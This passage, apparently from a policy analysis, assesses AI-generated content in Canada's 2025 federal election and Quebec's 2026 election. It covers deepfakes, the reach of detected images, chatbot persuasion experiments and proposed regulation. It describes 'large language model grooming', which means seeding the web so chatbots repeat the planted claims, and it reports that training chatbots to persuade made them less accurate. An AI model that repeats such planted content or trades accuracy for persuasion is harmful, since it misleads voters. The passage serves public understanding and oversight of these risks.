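which gives *p* = 0.051 / 0.771, or about 6.6%. The correction is small because the two mistakes partly cancel out. The missed fakes lower the count, while about one in eight of the flagged images was probably real. The hand-checked set contained only 163 fakes and 1,057 real images, so the corrected figure could easily be a percentage point too high or too low.

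The study also reports that AI images made up 9.2% of image posts from right-leaning accounts and 3.9% of those from left-leaning accounts. Much of that gap arose because left-leaning accounts were concentrated on Bluesky, where AI images were uncommon regardless of the poster's politics. On X alone, the figures were 9.7% and 6.5%. The study used a language model to infer each author's politics from five recent posts, often without a clear result, so even this narrower gap is approximate.

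Flagged images made up 7.9% of the X posts in the sample but drew only 0.5% of the views, so they averaged roughly one seventeenth as many views per post as other images. Politically harmful ones drew 0.1% of the views. About half of all the flagged images were either harmless political satire or symbolism, or had nothing to do with politics. Many of the non-political ones were simple logo edits. The accounts that posted the most AI images generally had modest followings.

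This is the best available evidence that AI images had little reach, but it covers a narrow part of the campaign. The study leaves out Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and it did not examine video. The six days it covers came well after the March surge in the Epstein story. The detector also missed about a fifth of the fakes in the test. If it missed the more realistic ones, which seems likely, the study counted views of similar fakes as views of real photographs.

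### The realistic exceptions

Livernoche and colleagues used a second AI model to sort the flagged images in the same data by apparent purpose. Images that imitated news pictures or real scenes, which they called "fabricated", were less common but drew more views than most other types of political image, including defamatory and hateful ones. The team concluded that the danger lay more in a few credible fakes aimed at a tense moment than in a large number of fakes.

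A video outside their sample fits that description. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) describes a clip that spread widely on TikTok the day before the vote. Its maker had replaced the audio of a real speech Carney gave about US tariffs on 27 March, so that he seemed to announce that the government would phase out older cars. Some commenters believed it, even though TikTok showed a label saying the creator had marked the clip as AI-generated and the name of the voice-cloning tool appeared on the video itself. DFRLab recorded over two million views before the clip came down, while Radio-Canada reported more than three million in one day.

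The clip's timing makes it weak evidence of an effect on the election. Two copies on X drew about 2.4 million and 1.5 million views, but both went up on 4 May, six days after the vote. Alarmed American users also helped it spread, and nobody has established how many Canadians saw it before the polls closed.

On 5 May a TikTok commentator with almost 200,000 followers, who usually covered US news, presented the invented car rules as official Canadian policy. The video drew almost four million views, more than DFRLab had recorded for the original. It contained none of the deepfake footage, so it had no altered image or cloned voice to detect.

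## How firm the finding of low impact is, and what it implies for later elections

Nobody has measured how many votes AI-generated content changed in 2025. The Media Ecosystem Observatory inferred that it changed few, because most of the content had a small audience, many people who noticed a fake recognised it as fake, and earlier experiments had found that political advertising rarely changes how people vote. This argument is strong for the national result but weaker for small shifts and for anything the researchers could not observe.

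A direct measurement would compare voters who saw the content with otherwise similar voters who did not, which the observatory's post-election survey could not do. Those who had heard the Epstein story, for example, probably followed politics more closely or already disliked Carney, so a difference in their votes would be weak evidence of the story's effect. An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly assigning who sees the content, but no study did that with the fakes of the 2025 campaign.

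Small shifts in the vote could still have mattered. The Liberals won 169 of the 343 seats, three short of a majority, according to Elections Canada's *Report on the 45th General Election of April 28, 2025* (2025). A few hundred votes in each of a few close districts can decide whether a government has a majority. Neither the survey nor a count of views could detect a change that small, though there is no evidence that AI content caused one.

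### What the researchers could not see

The observatory described researchers' access to platform data in Canada as the worst in at least a decade. Figures on likes and shares arrived up to three days late, so a fake that spread on the last weekend could have peaked before the team had any numbers for it. This was a practical problem, because the deepfake of Carney announcing new car rules spread the day before the vote.

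The team also had to choose between speed and depth, and often chose speed. Many research assistants began work with little training. The team never found an assistant who spoke Ukrainian, which left some communities poorly covered. Because the researchers used only public sources, they accepted that police inquiries or classified intelligence might contradict their findings.

Private messages were another gap in the evidence. Halfway through the campaign, Heidi Tworek, a public policy professor at the University of British Columbia, told CTV News that there didn't seem to be much AI-generated material on social media, but that a lot of it might be circulating "in private channels". That possibility is hard to dismiss, because the observatory's tipline could pick up a private message if someone reported it, but nobody could count how many others had received it. According to CTV News' *Surprises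 and old patterns* (2025), Tworek also thought that Canada's weak dollar and small population made fakes less profitable there, and that public warnings had made people more resilient. The economic explanation fits the campaign poorly, given the investment fraud on Facebook and the AI news channels run for advertising money on YouTube.

### What the official reviews ruled out

Two official reviews also found no serious harm, but they answered narrower questions than the observatory did.

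Elections Canada, the agency that runs federal elections, reported in September 2025 that neither it nor the federal election-threat task force had detected foreign interference, crime, a cyber incident or a coordinated disinformation campaign "impacting the administration of the event". Its staff had monitored 60 digital platforms in 22 languages for false claims about the voting process, such as rumours about ballot security and the use of pencils to mark ballots. The finding therefore concerns how the election was run, and it would still have been true if a deepfake had turned a million people against Carney, as long as people could vote and officials counted the ballots properly.

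The second review, the Government of Canada's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election*, appeared in October 2025. It contains the conclusions of a panel of five senior public servants, who decide during a campaign whether a threat is serious enough to announce to the public, and a report by the task force that briefs them, which draws on the intelligence agencies, the federal police and the foreign ministry. The panel concluded that no incident it reviewed had affected Canada's ability to hold a free and fair election. An incident could change some votes without meeting that high threshold.

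Before the campaign, the task force thought China highly likely to use AI tools to interfere. Afterwards it reported no significant use of generative AI by hostile states, and said that most foreign disinformation, whether made with AI or not, had failed to gain much visibility among Canadians. This finding adds something to the observatory's work because the task force had access to secret intelligence, but it covers only foreign states. The task force treated the cryptocurrency scams as part of a wider trend in online fraud and "not directly related" to the election, so the most serious AI incident in the observatory's records was barely covered in the government's assessment.

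The task force had trouble measuring reach as well. A WeChat account that it linked to a Chinese Communist Party commission published articles about Carney. The task force estimated that the articles had one to three million views, but could not tell how many of those views came from Canada. CP24's *‘Instances’ of foreign election interference observed, but didn’t impact 2025 vote* (2025) reports that a federal official conceded that keeping track of everything was "probably impossible" and that there were likely "things that we were unaware of".

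The reviews were also not fully independent of the observatory. Before the election, the panel consulted the research network that the observatory coordinates, and during the campaign it considered incidents the network had made public. The reviews' agreement is reassuring about interference by foreign states and the running of the vote, but it helps little in judging whether domestic fakes or frauds changed anyone's mind.

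### The case for a "warning stage"

The observatory called 2025 a warning because AI content was becoming better and more plentiful, platforms were slow to detect and remove it, and almost anyone could use the same tactics cheaply and on a large scale. The fraudulent advertisements are good evidence that enforcement was slow and the tactics were cheap.

The evidence that the volume of AI content rose is weaker, because the observatory had no comparable count from the 2021 election. In its surveys, the share of people who believed they had come across political misinformation about the election rose from 21% in 2021 to 34% in 2025. Those figures cover misinformation of every kind, and some of the rise may have come from people using the word more readily.

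The 2025 evidence falls well short of supporting the claim that the effect on later elections "could be catastrophic." Fakes were easy to make, but getting people to look at them was difficult. The AI images that Livernoche and colleagues counted on X drew few views, and making ten times as many would not by itself attract an audience. The danger those researchers identified, a single believable fake released at a tense moment, is more plausible. Better tools make it more likely, though the 2025 data aren't enough to estimate how likely.

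The observatory also worried about trust, but the largest attack on it that it recorded came from people rather than AI. It found 1,533 posts by influential Canadian accounts alleging election fraud, with at least 500,000 likes. Influencers wrote about 90% of the posts, and five influencers, all favourable to the Conservatives, attracted 59% of the engagement. About one in four Canadians reported hearing such claims. Afterwards, trust in the election fell by 3% among Conservative supporters and remained high overall. If commentators with large audiences did so little measurable damage, it is hard to conclude from this campaign that AI fakes with smaller audiences could do catastrophic damage next time.

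Other researchers have questioned similar predictions. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares forecasts of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" with the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. A University of British Columbia study that CTV News quoted during the campaign also rejected a "doomsday scenario", but its authors warned policymakers against complacency. That position seems about right for deepfakes. Limited damage in one election doesn't rule out serious damage in a closer race, but the observatory gave neither a probability nor a date, so no one can check its warning.

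### Persuasion by chatbot

All this evidence concerns online posts. Conversations with chatbots are private, so neither the observatory's post collection nor its avatars would have recorded them.

In an online experiment during the 2025 campaign, researchers tested how persuasive such conversations can be. Canadian voters talked for six to ten minutes with a chatbot that argued for either Carney or Poilievre. Lin, who co-wrote the research, reports in *Governing AI Persuasion*, a policy brief for the Mila AI institute in Montreal, that 1 in 11 people who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot switched to Carney, and 1 in 13 who talked to the pro-Poilievre chatbot switched to Poilievre. Lin puts the shifts at roughly ten percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 2 points for traditional television and digital advertising.

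The chatbots persuaded people mainly by supplying facts and claims, which worked better than stories, emotional appeals or personalised messages. The training methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a campaign that wanted the most persuasive chatbot might get one that misled people more often.

These effects are large, but the Canadian figures describe what participants said they would do. Lin's opening summary says voters "switched their votes", but the detailed results refer to "stated preferences". In the United States, about 30% of the immediate effect lasted more than a month. If the same were true in Canada, a nine-point shift would shrink to just under three points, which is still more than most advertising achieves.

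The experiment also supplied people willing to talk to a partisan chatbot for several minutes, whom a real campaign would have to find itself. As with deepfakes, the effect on an election would depend heavily on reach. About 19.8 million Canadians voted in 2025. If 1% of them had talked to a pro-Carney chatbot and 1 in 11 of those had switched, about 18,000 people would have changed their vote, an average of 52 in each electoral district. That would rarely decide a seat, and rival chatbots could cancel out part of the effect. If the chatbot had reached 20% of voters, the average would be about 1,050 per district, enough to change some results.

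Lin mentions politicians in the United States and Britain who were already trying out chatbots. But the experiment shows what a chatbot can do when instructed to persuade, and most people who ask ChatGPT about an election are not talking to a party's chatbot. Accuracy is the more immediate concern with ordinary chatbots.

### Quebec's election in 2026

The observatory studied chatbot use before the campaign for Quebec's provincial election of 5 October 2026. In *The Information Environment on the Eve of the 2026 Quebec Election*, Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026) found that nearly a third of Quebecers had used chatbots for information about politics. Among users, 57% had a fair amount or a lot of confidence that the answers were accurate, compared with 15% of non-users. But 63% of Quebecers were very or extremely concerned that AI-generated content could manipulate the public.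 Many people evidently worried about AI content in general while trusting the chatbot they used.

Three days after the vote, Bridgman, who led a study of chatbot activity during the campaign, told a House of Commons committee that an estimated 40% of Quebec voters had asked chatbots for election information. The Canadian Press' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* (2026) reports the estimate but does not explain how the researchers arrived at it. The rise from nearly a third to 40% may be real, but the two figures can't establish how quickly use grew, because the first covers any past political use and the second covers questions about this election.

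Bridgman also explained that the answers were often poor because almost all Quebec newsrooms had blocked chatbots from collecting their articles, "which means that AI chatbots are going elsewhere for information". Taylor Owen, a McGill professor who appeared at the same hearing, said that 39% of the voting advice ChatGPT gave in the last three weeks of the campaign came from one error-filled hobby website that its owner had built with AI.

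In the federal campaign, fraudsters exploited Meta's removal of news. In Quebec, the publishers withheld the news themselves, and an amateur's website filled the gap with no intent to deceive. Owen said there was "nothing nefarious" in what the website's owner, the chatbot companies or the publishers did, but that a large number of people had probably received false information. The 39% describes where ChatGPT's advice came from, not how many people received false information, and some of the advice taken from a website with errors could still have been correct.

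The Conservative MP Blaine Calkins replied, "If that can happen by accident, imagine what could happen potentially on purpose." The federal election-threat task force had already raised that possibility at a briefing in April 2025, when it warned about "large language model grooming", which means filling the web with text in the hope that AI models will absorb and repeat it. At the time, the task force was following a network of websites that recycled Russian state media. Hardly anyone visited those websites, but a chatbot could repeat their claims to people who never would. Their small audience is therefore less reassuring if a chatbot that answers millions of questions has absorbed their text.

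The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Weekly Update 1* (2026) recorded no major incident in the first week of Quebec's campaign. After the vote, Agence Science-Presse's *L'IA et les élections* (2026) concluded that AI-generated content had not had the impact people feared, either in Quebec or in other recent elections. This was a journalistic assessment and, as in 2025, nobody had measured whether AI changed votes. The best-documented problem of the Quebec campaign was that AI gave wrong answers to voters' questions, which supports a different warning from the one about deepfakes.

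### Proposed rules

Most of the observatory's recommendations to governments and platforms deal with the problems of 2025. It wants the government to require disclosure of who is behind political and financial advertisements at all times, and to let regulators audit platforms and penalise repeated failures. It also wants platforms to verify the identity of anyone whose advertisement refers to politics or a news organisation, and to check new advertisers more strictly during elections. These measures are well suited to dealing with the fake CBC advertisements.

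With access to platform data, accredited researchers and election authorities could replace estimates of reach with actual figures, though this would not stop any fakes. The observatory also asks platforms to publish regular, detailed reports on what they remove, as they do in the European Union.

Its call for mandatory disclosure of AI-generated content is less promising as a defence against deception. In 2025 the fraudsters ignored Meta's disclosure rule, and some viewers believed the fake car announcement despite TikTok's label. A legal requirement would be more useful against parties and other groups that operate openly and have something to lose. These groups are becoming more important. Kareem Allam, a political strategist, told CTV News in 2025 that Canadian parties were already relying heavily on AI to analyse data and write press releases.

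Canada's chief electoral officer, Stéphane Perrault, put transparency first when he addressed the same Commons committee on 3 November 2026. In Elections Canada's *Remarks of the Chief Electoral Officer before the Standing Committee* (2026), he argued that the early debate focused on deepfakes, but that AI has much deeper effects because it also changes how people find information. He repeated his 2024 recommendation that the law require labels on synthetic content in electoral communications. He understood this requirement to be within the scope of Bill C-34, which is separate from Bill C-25, the 2026 bill to amend the Canada Elections Act.

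Perrault also wants all electoral communications by parties, candidates and third parties to identify their source, which the law currently requires only for election advertising. He would require platforms with chatbots to point users to official or authoritative sources when they ask about the voting process. He suggested that Parliament consider a similar rule for questions about political positions, with party platforms and candidates' publications as possible sources.

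That last idea is the most relevant to the problem in Quebec, but would only partly solve it. A link to Elections Canada can correct a wrong polling date, and a party platform can show what a party promises, but a platform is a poor substitute for reporting on whether the promise is realistic or whether the party kept its previous one. As long as newsrooms block chatbots, that reporting will be missing from many answers.

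Lin proposes rules for chatbots that campaign for someone. Elections Canada treats online material as advertising only if placing it costs money, or normally would. A party can therefore put a persuasive chatbot on its own website without the authorisation statement that advertisements need, although the cost still counts as an election expense. Lin would have Elections Canada treat paid distribution of a chatbot as advertising, and would require partisan chatbots to identify themselves as AI and name their sponsor all year round. Sponsors would also keep a record of the instructions they give the chatbot, since no public archive could hold every conversation.

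Lin acknowledges that rules like these restrict political speech, but argues in the brief that Canadian courts have upheld limits on campaign spending because they make elections fairer, and that counting the cost of a chatbot applies the same principle. This argument is persuasive for spending, but it does less to justify a permanent disclosure rule outside election periods, which Lin would put in new AI legislation.

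In 2025 the federal panel withheld details of some foreign operations because few people had seen them and a public warning might have given them a larger audience. Under the observatory's procedure, staff must weigh the same risk before they publicise an incident, along with the risk that they will lose the public's trust by saying too little.
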